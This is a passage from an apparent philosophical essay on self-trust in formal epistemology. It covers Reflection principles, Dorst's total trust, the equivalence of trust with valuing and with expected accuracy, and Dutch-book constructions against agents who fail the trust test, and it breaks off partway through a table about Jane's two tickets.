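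Hardly anyone is certain that she will always update perfectly, so Briggs adds a second principle, Distorted Reflection. Under this principle, an agent's credence in a claim, given that her later credence will be r, should be r minus D, where D is the amount by which she expects r to exceed the credence her evidence will support. D is negative if she expects r to be too low. For LSQ, suppose no evidence you might receive could make it likely that you can fly. Then D is 0.99 minus your present credence that you can fly. Subtracting D from 0.99 gives your present credence, so the fact that you will be confident should not change it.

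For Persi, D is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. It stays the same if he talks faster when he is guessing, provided you know that you won't take this into account. There is then a 0.05 chance that he quickly says "heads", after which your probability for heads should still be 0.5, and a 0.45 chance that he slowly says "heads", after which it should be 1. So D is (0.5 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.45)/0.5 = 0.05, which means that a small chance of a large error calls for the same correction as a small error that is certain.

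Distorted Reflection follows from the rules of probability, so anyone with probabilistic credences obeys it automatically. It is useful in practice because it breaks a hard question into parts that are easier to estimate. But it assumes that conditionalising is the right way to respond to evidence, and Fuchs and Schack deny that coherence always demands this. They imagine a physicist who records 4,000 zeros and ones from an experiment with photons. Conditionalising on roughly equal numbers of each leaves him with a credence of about 0.5 that the next digit will be a one. Then he notices that his string matches the first 4,000 binary digits of π, and he becomes 99 per cent confident that the match will continue. Fuchs and Schack think he hasn't been incoherent, because he never expected to revise his opinions in this way. The abstract of a 1999 paper listed among van Fraassen's *Selected Papers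 on Epistemology* also limits conditionalising to special conditions, such as those of a scientific experiment. So these authors treat Reflection as the general requirement and conditionalising as the special case, the reverse of Briggs's view.

On either view, an agent might satisfy Reflection without thinking herself infallible. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe Rational Joe, who expects to misjudge his evidence sometimes, but by as much in one direction as in the other. He satisfies Reflection if his errors cancel out at each value of r, since D is then zero throughout, but not if they cancel out only overall.

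### An agent who overreacts

Suppose an agent's credence that a treatment works is 0.5. She is about to see the result of a test that is right 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the treatment works. A good result should raise her credence to 0.6, and a bad one should lower it to 0.4. But she knows that she overreacts to test results and will move to 0.9 or 0.1 instead.

The two results are equally likely, so she expects her later credence to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as now. But she violates Reflection, because her current credence that the treatment works, given that her later credence will be 0.9, is 0.6. In Briggs's terms, D is 0.3 after a good result and −0.3 after a bad one. These differences cancel in the average, so an observer who checked only the average would think that she trusted herself.

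Suppose that after the test someone will offer her, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the treatment works. If the result is good, her probability that the treatment works will be 0.9, and she will buy the ticket. By her current estimate, the ticket would be worth only 60 cents given a good result, so she would be overpaying by 20 cents. If the result is bad, she will refuse the ticket. Since a good result has probability 0.5, she now expects to lose 10 cents on average if she sees the result. If she never sees it, her probability will stay at 0.5, and she will refuse the ticket and lose nothing. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 10 cents to avoid seeing the result.

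Whether her overreaction costs her money depends on the price. The figures below are her present expected gains, in cents.

| Price of the ticket | Doesn't see the result | Sees it and responds correctly | Sees it and overreacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 45 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 55 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

If the ticket costs 45 or 55 cents, the exaggeration doesn't change her choices. She buys after a good result whether her credence is 0.9 or 0.6, and refuses after a bad one whether it is 0.1 or 0.4. At either price, the test is worth 2.5 cents to her. If the ticket costs 30 cents, she does worse by looking at the result, because after a bad one she will turn down a ticket that is worth 40 cents. So she can have good reason to rely on her later credence for one decision and not for another, even when both are about the same treatment.

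I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who is certain she will conditionalise never expects to do worse by looking at free information before she decides. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, argues that it can be rational to refuse free information when she lacks this certainty. For example, Neth prefers not to know students' names when grading their papers. If a grader knows that a paper is by George, who got an A on his first paper, she might treat that A as better evidence about the new paper than it is.

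The grader can rationally look away without being certain that she will overreact, or even thinking it likely. Suppose she thinks the price of the ticket is equally likely to be 55 or 80 cents, and let q be her credence that she will overreact. Looking gains her 2.5 cents if the price is 55. If the price is 80, it costs her 10 cents if she overreacts and nothing otherwise. She therefore expects looking to be worth 1.25 − 5q cents, which is negative whenever q is above 0.25. In that case she is right to look away, even if she would in fact always respond correctly.

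### Tying one's hands

If she doesn't look at the result, she also loses whatever the test could have taught her. She could instead bind herself, before looking, to pay at most 60 cents if the result is good and at most 40 if it is bad. If the price is equally likely to be 55 or 80 cents and she is certain to overreact, looking without these limits has an expected value of −3.75 cents, compared with 0 for not looking and 1.25 for looking with the limits. Binding herself and then looking is therefore the best of the three options if binding herself costs less than 1.25 cents.

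The story of Ulysses contains both remedies. He had his men tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens but not act on the song's effect on him. His men plugged their ears so that they would not hear it. Fuchs and Schack describe Ulysses as accepting incoherence and making it harmless, and his crew as avoiding incoherence by not hearing the song.

The commitment has to be binding, however. After a good result, the agent with the test will have a credence of 0.9 and will regard her 60-cent limit as a mistake. If the ticket costs 80 cents, she will expect to gain 10 cents by buying it, and she will pay up to that much to get out of her commitment. Someone who could sell her the limit and then the release from it would profit from her change of mind. It therefore helps to hand the decision to another person, as the drinker does with her car keys.

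None of this is necessary if she can correct her opinion once she has formed it. *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. The doctor can lower her confidence, check her work again or ask a colleague. If the agent with the test could do the same, she would end up at 0.6 after a good result and would have nothing to guard against. She needs to act in advance only because she expects to be at 0.9 and to see nothing wrong with it.

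An agent who acts in advance relies on her present opinions, which may be worse than her later ones. In an example from Briggs, an agnostic is considering a university where the professors hold that one may choose what to believe, and she expects that studying there would raise her credence that God exists to 0.9. If she thinks the professors would just wear her down, she should give that later credence no weight, and she has a reason to stay away. If she thinks they would teach her to notice evidence she has been bad at gathering, then her present credence, conditional on ending up at 0.9, should already be 0.9, and staying away would only keep her from learning something. If she can't tell which would happen, that conditional credence should be somewhere between her present credence and 0.9, and whether to enrol depends on what she would do differently as a believer.

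## Testing whether an agent trusts herself

An agent who is certain of her own credences, both now and later, can test whether she trusts her later self by checking whether she satisfies Reflection. An agent with opaque credences can't use this test, because she violates Reflection however good her judgement is. She needs a weaker test, but one she would still fail if she could see that her opinions point away from the truth.

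### Why Reflection cannot be the test

In the earlier credence table with two worlds, the agent has credence 0.7 in world *a* if *a* is actual and 0.4 if *b* is. Conditional on her having the credences in the first row, her credence in *a* is 1, because she has those credences only in *a*. Reflection requires this conditional credence to be 0.7.

The conflict is general because, as we saw, present Reflection requires every credence function she might have to assign probability 1 to its being hers. Dorst and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to deference towards anyone else. For example, an agent who is certain of her own credences today cannot satisfy Reflection towards tomorrow's credences if she thinks they might be opaque. Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, credits a general proof to Dov Samet and remarks that philosophers had for decades used Reflection to study uncertainty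 about credences, rarely noticing that it rules out such uncertainty.

Violating Reflection can also be sensible. In an example of Dorst's, three engineers share complicated evidence about whether a plane is safe. Hiedi's credence that it is safe is 0.9, Lois's is 0.5 and Mil's is 0.7. Mil is inclined to side with Lois, but she has gone up to 0.7 out of respect for Hiedi, who is more of an expert. She isn't sure which of the three credences the evidence supports. If she learns that it supports 0.7, she also learns that Hiedi got it wrong. She didn't know that when she arrived at 0.7, so she should drop to 0.6. An opaque agent is in a similar position when she learns what her own credence is, because she too gets information she didn't have when she formed it.

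### New Reflection and the unmarked clock

In 2013 Adam Elga proposed a repair called New Reflection. It requires the agent's credence in a claim, given that p is the credence function in force, to equal the credence p assigns to the claim given that p is in force. Mil satisfies it if she moves to 0.6. The agent with two worlds satisfies it by becoming certain of *a*, since the first row also makes *a* certain given that it is the right row. If p isn't opaque, p already assigns a credence of 1 to its being in force, so adding that information changes nothing and New Reflection is the same as Reflection.

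However, New Reflection governs only the opinions an agent would have if she found out which credence function was in force. It hardly limits the opinions she acts on until then, as Dorst shows with an unmarked clock. Tim sets the clock's only hand at random to one of twelve positions, and an agent will glimpse it as she walks past his office. After the glimpse she will spread her credence equally over the true position and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 2, she will have credence 1/3 in each of 1, 2 and 3.

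She satisfies New Reflection. Each position has its own row in her credence table, so learning which row is in force tells her where the hand is. Conditional on the row for position 2 being in force, her prior credence that the hand is at 2 is therefore 1. That row also assigns credence 1 to the hand being at 2, conditional on the row being in force. The same is true of the other eleven positions.

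The glimpse is certain to make her opinion worse on whether the hand is at an odd or an even position, and she knows this both before and after she looks. Before the glimpse, she has credence 1/2 in each. If the hand is at position 2, which is even, the glimpse leads her to give 2/3 to odd, because both neighbouring positions are odd. The same happens at every position, so she always gives 2/3 to the wrong answer. She can't correct the error afterwards by reversing her opinion, because she doesn't know which way she leans. With the hand at 2, she leans towards odd but is two-thirds confident that she leans towards even.

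The clock example comes from Williamson, and Dorst reports that Elga designed New Reflection to permit this description of it. Dorst thinks that was a mistake, since evidence that is certain to point the wrong way is no guide to anything. Others are willing to accept that rational credences can behave like this. A test of self-trust doesn't have to settle whether her credences are rational, because either way she would be foolish to let them decide an odd-or-even bet when she could rely on her earlier opinion instead.

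Comparing averages doesn't expose her either. Before the glimpse, she expects her later credence in odd to be 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.5, the same as now. The coin agent, by contrast, expects her credence in heads to rise from 0.5 to 0.75, although nothing she will learn could mislead her in this way.

### Trust in claims

Dorst's proposal replaces exact credences with thresholds. In its simplest form, it requires one's credence in a claim to be at least t, conditional on the trusted credence in that claim being at least t.

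The words "at least" avoid Mil's problem. When she learned that the right credence was exactly 0.7, she ruled out 0.9, which gave her a reason to lower her credence. If she learns only that the right credence is at least 0.7, she rules out 0.5 and keeps 0.9 open. The later version of Dorst's *Evidence* turns this into an argument. If learning that the trusted credence is at least t made someone less confident of a claim, learning that it is below t would make her more confident. She would then be treating a high credence as a sign that the claim is false, so she would not be treating the credence as a guide.

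Applied to a claim's negation, the principle also requires that, given that the trusted credence in the claim is at most t, one's own credence is at most t. The two requirements do not together imply Reflection, as the coin agent shows. Tomorrow's credence in heads will be at least 0.5 in both worlds, so today's credence in heads, given that tomorrow's will be at least 0.5, is 0.5. Given that tomorrow's will be at most 0.5, today's is 0, because the coin must have landed tails. Both requirements allow these credences. But given that tomorrow's credence will be exactly 0.5, today's is also 0, whereas Reflection requires 0.5.

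This simple principle already limits how much an agent can doubt herself. If she has credence s that her credence in a claim is at least t, her credence in the claim must be at least s × t. Someone who is 0.9 confident that she is at least 0.9 confident of rain must be at least 0.81 confident of rain. If her credence in rain is 0.1, her credence that it is 0.2 or higher can be at most 0.5. Jane stays within these limits. In her low row she has credence 0.5 that her credence in rain is at least 0.6, so her credence in rain must be at least 0.3. It is 0.4. But she violates the principle, as the full test will show.

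Dorst's principle Trust adds that the requirement must hold under any supposition. Given q, and given that the trusted credence in p conditional on q is at least t, one's own credence in p should be at least t. An agent values the trusted credences if, for every decision problem, she expects to do at least as well by acting on them as by choosing now. Dorst proved that Trust is equivalent to valuing for agents who share a single set of initial opinions and are unsure only what evidence to conditionalise on, and he conjectured that the equivalence held for all agents.

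### From claims to quantities

Dorst and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2021 with a counterexample that two of them found by computer. It has three worlds, to which the agent today assigns credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. Tomorrow her credences will be as follows.

| If the actual world is | credence in *a* | credence in *b* | credence in *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
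| *b* | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| *c* | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

She satisfies Trust for every claim about these worlds. But suppose she is offered a gamble that wins 29 in *a*, loses 3 in *b* and loses 13 in *c*. Tomorrow its expected value will be 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the world, so she is sure to accept it. Its expected value today is 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26. She therefore knows that tomorrow she will accept a gamble that she would reject today.

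To catch cases like this, the principle has to cover quantities as well as claims. Total trust requires that, for every quantity X and number x, one's expectation of X, given that the trusted expectation of X is at least x, is itself at least x. In symbols:

E(X | E*(X) ≥ x) ≥ x

Here E is the trusting agent's expectation, and E* is the trusted expectation, whatever it turns out to be. The principle for claims is the special case where X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, because her expectation of X is then her credence in the claim. In the example, tomorrow's expectation of the gamble is certain to be at least 0.3, but today's expectation given that fact is still −0.26, so total trust fails.

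With three worlds, the difference between the principles can be drawn in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty in one world, and each credence function is a point. The credence functions that give a quantity X an expectation of exactly x form a straight line, with higher expectations on one side and lower ones on the other. Total trust requires that when the agent learns which side of any such line the trusted credences lie on, her own credences end up on that side. Trust covers only lines parallel to an edge, which come from claims, and lines through a corner, which come from conditional claims. In the counterexample, the line that separates today's credences from all of tomorrow's possible credences is of neither kind, so Trust doesn't cover it.

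Requiring agreement about regions with bent edges as well would be too strict, even when the expert knows her own mind. Suppose a friend looked out of the window at noon and knows whether it was raining, so her credence in rain is either 1 or 0. You can know this and defer to her completely without being certain yourself whether it was raining.

### How to run the test

Isaacs and Levinstein give a condition for failure of self-trust that applies directly to an agent's present opinions. They say an agent does not trust herself if, at some world, there are a quantity X and a number x such that her expectation of X conditional on her expectation of X being at least x is below x.

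To apply this test, we choose X and x and mark every world in the credence table where her expectation of X is at least x. We then take one row of the table, condition it on the actual world being marked, and calculate the expectation of X. Even one result below x means she fails the test. We can ignore any row that gives the marked worlds zero credence for that choice of X and x. To test whether she trusts her later self, we mark the worlds using her later expectations and condition today's credences instead.

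For Jane, let X be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and let x be 0.6. Her expectation of X is at least 0.6 in the two worlds where her credence in rain is high. The low row assigns those worlds credences of 0.2 with rain and 0.3 without, so her credence in rain given that she is in one of them is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. This is below 0.6, so Jane fails. In her low worlds, she would be no more confident of rain if she learned that she was confident of it. Isaacs and Levinstein don't think this makes her irrational. Her credences may be as hidden from her as a stranger's, and she may have as little reason to rely on them.

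For the clock agent, let X be 1 if the hand is at an odd position and 0 otherwise, and let x be 2/3. After the glimpse, her expectation of X is at least 2/3 only if the hand is at an even position. Conditional on the hand being at an even position, her credence that it is at an odd one is 0, so she fails the test. She fails whether we condition the credences she has before the glimpse or any of the twelve rows she might have afterwards.

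The coin agent passes the test for every X and x, as she must to trust herself. We can check them all because there are only two worlds. Let X be h if the coin lands heads and k if it lands tails. Tomorrow, her expectation of X will be h if the coin has landed heads and (h + k)/2 if it has landed tails. There are three cases.

| Where x falls | Marked worlds | Today's expectation of X, given those worlds |
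|---|---|---|
| no higher than h or (h + k)/2 | heads and tails | (h + k)/2 |
| above (h + k)/2 but no higher than h | heads | h |
| above h but no higher than (h + k)/2 | tails | k |

In the top two cases, the answer is at least x by assumption. In the last case, (h + k)/2 is above h, so k is higher still, and the answer is again at least x. If x is above both expectations, no world is marked and there is nothing to check. So today the coin agent totally trusts her later self, even though she violates Reflection. She will also trust herself tomorrow. If the coin lands tails, her credences will still be 0.5 and 0.5, so the same table applies. If it lands heads, she will be certain of heads, and her expectation will be h whenever the heads world is marked.

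The unstable agent, whose credence in heads will change in the same way, fails. In Zollman and Dorst's example, she rules out today a world where the coin lands heads and she doesn't notice, but if the coin lands tails, she will give that world a credence of 0.5 tomorrow. Let X be 1 in that world and 0 elsewhere, and let x be 0.5. Today, her expectation of X given that tomorrow's will be at least 0.5 is still 0, which is less than x. Both agents violate Reflection about heads, but only the unstable agent will give credence to something she is now sure is false.

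### A shortcut for whole tables

A table with many worlds has far too many quantities to check one by one, but Dorst and colleagues proved that it is enough to check the rows. An agent totally trusts the credences in a table if and only if her own credences are a weighted average of the rows she thinks might be in force, and each of those rows is a weighted average of its own informed version and the other rows it leaves open. A row's informed version is the credences in that row after conditioning on the claim that the row is in force.

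The coin agent's tails row is (0.5, 0.5), with heads listed first. It passes because it is an equal mixture of its informed version, (0, 1), and the only other row, (1, 0). The heads row also passes, since it is the same as its informed version. Today's credences are the same as the tails row, so they pass as well.

Jane's high row gives probability 0.3 to the world in which both it rains and her credence is low. The informed version of the high row gives that world 0, and her low row gives it 0.2. No weighted average of 0 and 0.2 is 0.3, so she fails the test.

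In the clock example, the row for position 2 leaves open the rows for 1 and 3. But the row for 1 gives some credence to position 12, and the row for 3 gives some to position 4. The row for 2 gives no credence to either position, so the rows for 1 and 3 can have no weight in the average. That leaves only the informed version, which gives full credence to position 2, but she isn't certain that the hand is there.

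Whether an agent passes the test can depend on small differences in the table. In an example from the same paper, there are three worlds, and the rows for *a* and *c* are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). If the row for *b* is (5/16, 8/16, 3/16), an agent who gives each world a credence of 1/3 trusts the table. But if 1/16 is moved from *c* to *a* in that row, making it (6/16, 8/16, 2/16), no agent who gives all three worlds some credence can trust the whole table. A gamble that wins 5 in *a*, loses 1 in *b* and loses 10 in *c* then has a positive expectation only in the row for *b*, so it looks attractive only in *b*, where it is certain to lose.

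Under this condition, an agent's doubts about herself move her from her informed opinion, the one she would have without those doubts, towards the other opinions she might have. Reflection allows a row to be either entirely informed opinion or entirely a mixture of the other rows. Total trust also allows everything in between, so it permits opacity.

Some philosophers will think the condition is still too strict, because anyone who totally trusts her present expectations must be certain that she is certain whenever she is certain of anything. Suppose an agent has credence 0 in a claim but thinks her credence might be higher. Conditional on her credence being higher, she still gives the claim credence 0, so she fails the condition. The clock agent fails in this way. With the hand at 2, she is certain that it isn't at 4, but she thinks it might be at 3, in which case she would not be certain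 that it isn't at 4. Dorst acknowledges that many will want to reject the requirement, and those persuaded by Williamson's argument against luminosity have a reason to. But they have to accept that an agent can know her credences would lead her to choose badly.

### Letting one's credences decide

The practical interest of the test comes from its equivalence to valuing. The connection begins with Good's theorem. Suppose that exactly one of several claims E₁, …, Eₙ is true, and that an agent with credence function c has to choose an act a. If EU(a | E) is the expected utility of a given E, the theorem is:

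Σᵢ c(Eᵢ) × maxₐ EU(a | Eᵢ) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

The right-hand side is what she expects if she chooses now, and the left-hand side is what she expects if she chooses with credences conditional on whichever Eᵢ is true. To prove that the left-hand side is at least as high, let a* be the best act by her present credences. Its expected utility is the average of EU(a* | Eᵢ), weighted by c(Eᵢ). For each Eᵢ, the best act given Eᵢ is at least as good as a*, so the average over the best acts is at least as high. The proof assumes that her choice of act has no bearing on which Eᵢ is true or on anything else that affects the outcome.

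Isaacs and Levinstein emphasise that nobody has to learn anything for the theorem to hold, since it only compares two sets of credences one might choose by. They also warn that it concerns one fixed function c. If Jane's credence in rain is low, the theorem guarantees that she expects to do at least as well with her low row conditioned on the truth about which row she is in. Conditioned either way, that row gives rain 0.4. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about acting on whatever credence she actually has, which might be 0.6. It also doesn't cover the clock, because it requires a set of claims of which exactly one is true, and the groups of three positions that the glimpses leave open overlap.

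Valuing removes the restriction to a fixed function. An agent values a set of credences, whatever they turn out to be, if, in every decision problem, she expects to do at least as well by taking the option they recommend as by taking any particular option herself. Dorst and colleagues proved that she values them if and only if she totally trusts them.

One half of the proof constructs a decision problem from a failed test. Suppose her expectation of X, given that the trusted expectation is at least x, is a, which is less than x. Let her choose between X and a fixed amount s that lies between a and x and exceeds every trusted expectation below x. Someone who acts on the trusted expectations will take X exactly when they are at least x. But in those cases she expects X to be worth only a, which is less than s, and in all other cases she gets s either way. So she would rather take s from the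 start.

For example, Jane might be offered a choice between 50 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If her credence in rain is low, she thinks the ticket is worth 40 cents. If she lets her credences decide, whatever they are, she is equally likely to take the ticket or the money, so she expects 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 50 = 45 cents. She would do better to take the 50 cents regardless. The clock agent does worse when she chooses between 50 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if the hand is at an odd position. After the glimpse she will take the ticket only when it is worthless, so beforehand she expects 25 cents, when she could have 50.

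The other half of the proof shows that if she doesn't value the trusted credences, she fails the test for some quantity. Delegating means taking whatever option the trusted credences recommend. Suppose she expects some fixed option O to do better than delegating. If she were certain that the trusted expectation of O's advantage was zero or less, she would already fail the test, because her own expectation of that advantage is positive. The remaining case is that the trusted expectation is positive in some worlds she considers possible. For each world she considers possible, take the option recommended there and calculate its expected advantage over delegating, using the trusted credences in that world. Let m be the largest of these advantages, and F the option that has it.

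Let X be F's advantage over delegating. F must be the recommended option in every world where the trusted expectation of X is at least m, because any other recommended option would have a margin there larger than m, which is impossible. (This sets aside ties, which take more work.) Where F is recommended, delegating means taking F, so X is zero. Her expectation of X, given that the trusted expectation is at least m, is therefore 0. Since m is positive, she fails the test.

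The coin agent can therefore leave any decision about the coin until tomorrow without expecting to do worse. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 80 cents. She would refuse it today. Tomorrow she will buy it only if she has learned that the coin landed heads, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 cents to her.

### Expecting to be more accurate

Intuitively, we let experts decide for us because we expect their opinions to be closer to the truth than our own. Dorst and colleagues show that this is correct, provided we measure closeness in enough different ways.

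They prove that an agent totally trusts someone's expectation of X if and only if, on every strictly proper measure of inaccuracy, she expects it to be at least as accurate as her own. A measure is strictly proper if anyone with probabilistic credences expects her own estimate of a quantity to be less inaccurate than any other particular number. One example is the square of the difference between the estimate and the truth.

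Squared error gives the right result for both the clock agent and the coin agent. The clock agent's credence of 0.5 in odd has a squared error of 0.25 before the glimpse, and her credence afterwards will have a squared error of (2/3)² ≈ 0.44 wherever the hand is. The coin agent's squared error is 0.25 today, and tomorrow it will be 0 if the coin lands heads and 0.25 if it lands tails.

But squared error alone can miss a failure. Suppose a milder version of the agent who overreacts to a medical test that is right 60 per cent of the time has credence 0.5 that the treatment works. She will move to 0.65 after a good result, when she should move to 0.6, and to 0.35 after a bad one, when she should move to 0.4. She expects her squared error to fall from 0.25 now to 0.6 × 0.35² + 0.4 × 0.65² = 0.2425 after the result. But her credence that the treatment works, given that her later credence will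 be at least 0.65, is only 0.6, so she fails the trust test. She would also expect to lose by acting on her later credence if a ticket that pays $1 if the treatment works cost 62 cents. Another strictly proper measure, which counts mainly whether a credence is on the right side of 0.62, would detect the failure.

It also matters which quantities we measure accuracy for. Levinstein showed in 2019 that if we measure only the accuracy of credences in claims, expecting greater accuracy is equivalent to the simple threshold principle, which is weaker than total trust. To detect the failure of trust in the gamble with payoffs of 29, −3 and −13, we have to measure the accuracy of estimates. Some philosophers think that squared error is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, an agent can expect her later self to be more accurate and still have good reason not to let her decide.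 Dorst and colleagues take this as a reason to accept many measures, though someone committed to squared error could just as well conclude that greater accuracy does not always lead to better decisions.

### Agents who know their own minds

If the trusted credences are certain to be introspective, valuing them is equivalent to satisfying Reflection towards them. Reflection is sufficient because, conditional on p being the credence function in force, an agent who satisfies it assigns every option the same expected utility as p does. She therefore rates the option that is best according to p at least as highly as any other. This holds for every function she thinks might be in force, so when she averages over them, she never expects to lose by delegating.

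For the converse, suppose her credence in some claim, given that p is in force, is below a price t, while p's credence in it is above t. We can offer her a $1 ticket on the claim at price t, with the sale cancelled unless p is in force. Since p is introspective, anyone who has p is certain that the sale will go ahead, and buys the ticket. The agent expects this purchase to lose money, so she doesn't value the trusted credences. If her credence is above t and p's is below it, the same argument applies to the claim's negation.

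When p is opaque, this second argument shows only that an agent who values the trusted credences must satisfy New Reflection, not that she must satisfy Reflection. Someone who has p isn't certain that p is in force, so she evaluates the ticket using her credence in the claim given that p is in force. That is why an introspective agent can still use Reflection as her test, while the coin agent can violate it without losing anything.

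### Trust about one question

Most people trust others, and their own later opinions, only about some things. You might trust your future self about how busy you will be next month but not about how hard you should work today. To test for trust about a single question, we can restrict X to quantities whose value depends only on the answer to that question. Dorst and colleagues note that if the question has just two answers, the test needs only the simple threshold principle.

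The clock agent looks better by this standard. Before the glimpse, she trusts her later opinion about whether the hand is at 2. Her later credence that it is at 2 will be 1/3 if the hand is at 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Her present credence that it is at 2 is exactly 1/3 given that her later credence will be at least 1/3, and 0 given that her later credence will be 0. She should let her later self bet on whether the hand is at 2, but not on whether it is at an odd or even number.

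When the test is restricted in this way, an agent who knows her own mind can also trust her later opinion while violating Reflection. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, and it rains in the first two. In the first world she will become certain of rain, and in the fourth she will become certain of no rain. In the second and third she will know only that she is in one of the two, and her credence in rain will be 0.6. Given that her later credence will be 0.6, her present credence in rain is 0.5, so she violates Reflection. But given that it will be at least 0.6, her present credence is 2/3, and given that it will be at most 0.6, it is 1/3. She therefore trusts her later opinion about rain.

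However, she trusts it only for bets on rain alone. The claim that it rains and her later credence in rain is 0.6 is true only in the second world. In the middle two worlds, her later credence in this claim is also 0.6, but her present credence in the claim, given that her later credence in it is at least 0.6, is only 0.5. So she shouldn't let her later self spend 55 cents on a ticket on rain that is good only if her later credence in rain is 0.6.

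Dorst and colleagues proved that restricted trust is equivalent to expecting greater accuracy about each quantity the question settles. They also showed that if an agent values someone's credences for decisions that depend only on the question, she trusts them about it. They conjectured the converse but did not prove it.

Giacomo Molinari has extended total trust to agents with imprecise credences, whose opinions form a set of credence functions. Such an agent has a range of expectations for each quantity, so anyone testing her has to choose which part of the range to use. Isaacs and Levinstein mention that some philosophers think imprecise credences describe an opaque agent better than precise ones. But if we said that Jane's credence in rain was the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6 in every world, we would no longer be describing someone who buys a rain ticket at 50 cents in some worlds and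 refuses it in others.

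## Constructing bets against an agent who fails the test

If an agent doesn't trust her later expectations, there is some choice she would rather not make using them. A bookie can profit by selling her protection against that choice now and offering her the choice later. The protection exactly cancels the result of the choice, so she loses what she paid for it.

### Protection against a later choice

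Suppose an agent knows her present credence function c and fails the test for some quantity X and number x. Let B be the set of worlds where her later expectation of X is at least x. Then her present expectation of X given B is some number a less than x.

Today the bookie offers her a bet that pays x − X in B and nothing elsewhere, for a fee f that she pays in every world. Its expected value is c(B) × (x − a) − f, so she accepts if the fee is below c(B) × (x − a). Later he offers to sell her X for x. She buys it if her expectation of X is then at least x, which is true in exactly the worlds in B. In B, her total is (x − X) + (X − x) − f = −f. Outside B, the bet pays nothing and she doesn't buy X, so she again loses f.

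If her later expectation is exactly x, she will be indifferent about buying. With finitely many worlds, the bookie can avoid this by lowering his price slightly. As long as the price stays above a, and above every later expectation that is below x, she will strictly prefer to buy in B and to refuse elsewhere.

A bookie can exploit the agent who overreacts to a medical test, raising her probability that the treatment works from 0.5 to 0.9 after a good result when she should raise it only to 0.6. He plans to offer her, after the result, a ticket that pays $1 if the treatment works, for 80 cents. She now estimates that the ticket will be worth 60 cents if the result is good, so protection against buying it is worth 0.5 × (80 − 60) = 10 cents to her, and he charges her 5 cents for it.

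| Her gain or loss, in cents | Good result, treatment works | Good result, treatment fails | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today: fee | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Today: protection | −20 | +80 | 0 |
| Later: buys the ticket for 80 | +20 | −80 | refuses |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

She would accept any fee below 10 cents. She would also pay up to 10 cents to avoid seeing the result if she knew that the ticket would cost 80 cents. She would pay less if her fault were smaller. If she raised her probability only to 0.65 after a good result, and the ticket cost 62 cents, the protection would be worth 1 cent to her. But the bookie can sell her a thousand tickets instead of one, so her sure loss depends on the stakes as well as on how badly she will judge the evidence.

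The bets against the car buyer have the same structure. Together, her two morning bets gave her 65 cents minus the value of the ticket if the salesman persuaded her, and cost her 15 cents if he didn't. This is equivalent to paying 15 cents for protection against buying the ticket for 80 cents.

Sometimes B contains every world. The agent who satisfied Dorst's principle Trust but failed total trust knew that tomorrow she would accept a gamble that wins 29, loses 3 or loses 13, depending on the world, although its expected value today is −0.26. So today she will pay 0.2 to take the opposite side. When she accepts the original gamble tomorrow, the two gambles cancel and she is 0.2 poorer in every world.

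Dorst and colleagues generalise this to decisions with any number of options. Suppose she expects a fixed option O to do better than S, the option her later self will choose, whatever it turns out to be. Today the bookie charges her a small fee for a bet that pays O − S. Later he offers her all the original options, but with O's payoff subtracted from each. Subtracting the same payoff from every option doesn't change which one she likes best, so she still chooses S, which now pays S − O. The two payoffs cancel, and she loses the fee.

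### Why passing the test protects her

In these examples the bookie decides in advance what he will offer. Isaacs and Levinstein call a bet a fixed option if the agent can buy it in every world at the same price. A fixed-option Dutch book is a set of such bets where, in every world, the ones she accepts add up to a loss. The bookie may not charge her whatever she is willing to pay, because the price would then vary with her credences.

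Since the bookie's offers are fixed, he doesn't have to work out what the agent thinks before making one. This answers Rescorla's complaint that the bookie might misjudge whether the salesman had persuaded the car buyer. Someone still has to establish which worlds are in B before the protection can pay out. For the medical test, they only need to look at the result.

No book of this kind can exploit an agent who totally trusts her later expectations. Let Y be any bet that a bookie will offer her later. She will accept it if her expectation of Y is then at least 0. Total trust, with X = Y and x = 0, implies that her present expectation of Y, given that she will accept it, is at least 0. If she refuses, she gains and loses nothing. So she doesn't expect to lose by receiving the offer, and the same holds for any number of later offers. She also won't accept a bet today unless its expected value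 is at least 0. So the expected value of all her bets together is at least 0, which would be impossible if she lost money in every world.

This argument assumes that each later offer is a single bet and that she accepts it when indifferent. The equivalence of total trust and valuing extends the argument to choices among several options and to other ways of breaking ties. The equivalence also rules out slightly weaker books, in which she is certain she won't gain and thinks she might lose.

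A bookie's plan fails against the coin agent, who will be certain of heads if the coin lands heads and stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Suppose he wants to sell her a $1 ticket on heads for 45 cents if the coin lands tails. He must also make the offer if it lands heads, and then she will buy the ticket and gain 55 cents. To win those 55 cents back, he could get her to bet against heads today. But since her credence in heads is now 0.5, she would want to receive at least 55 cents if the coin lands tails. She would then break even on heads and, after losing 45 cents on the ticket, be at least 10 cents ahead on tails.

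### Two tickets for Jane

An agent with opaque credences may lose money on bets she makes all at once. Isaacs and Levinstein offer Jane, whose credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, two tickets at 25 cents each. One pays $1 if it rains and her credence in rain is low, and the other pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence in rain is high.

| If Jane's credence in rain is | Value to her of the rain-and-low ticket | Value to her of the dry-and-high ticket | What she buys |
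|---|---|---|---|
| high | 30 cents | 20 cents | rain-and-low |
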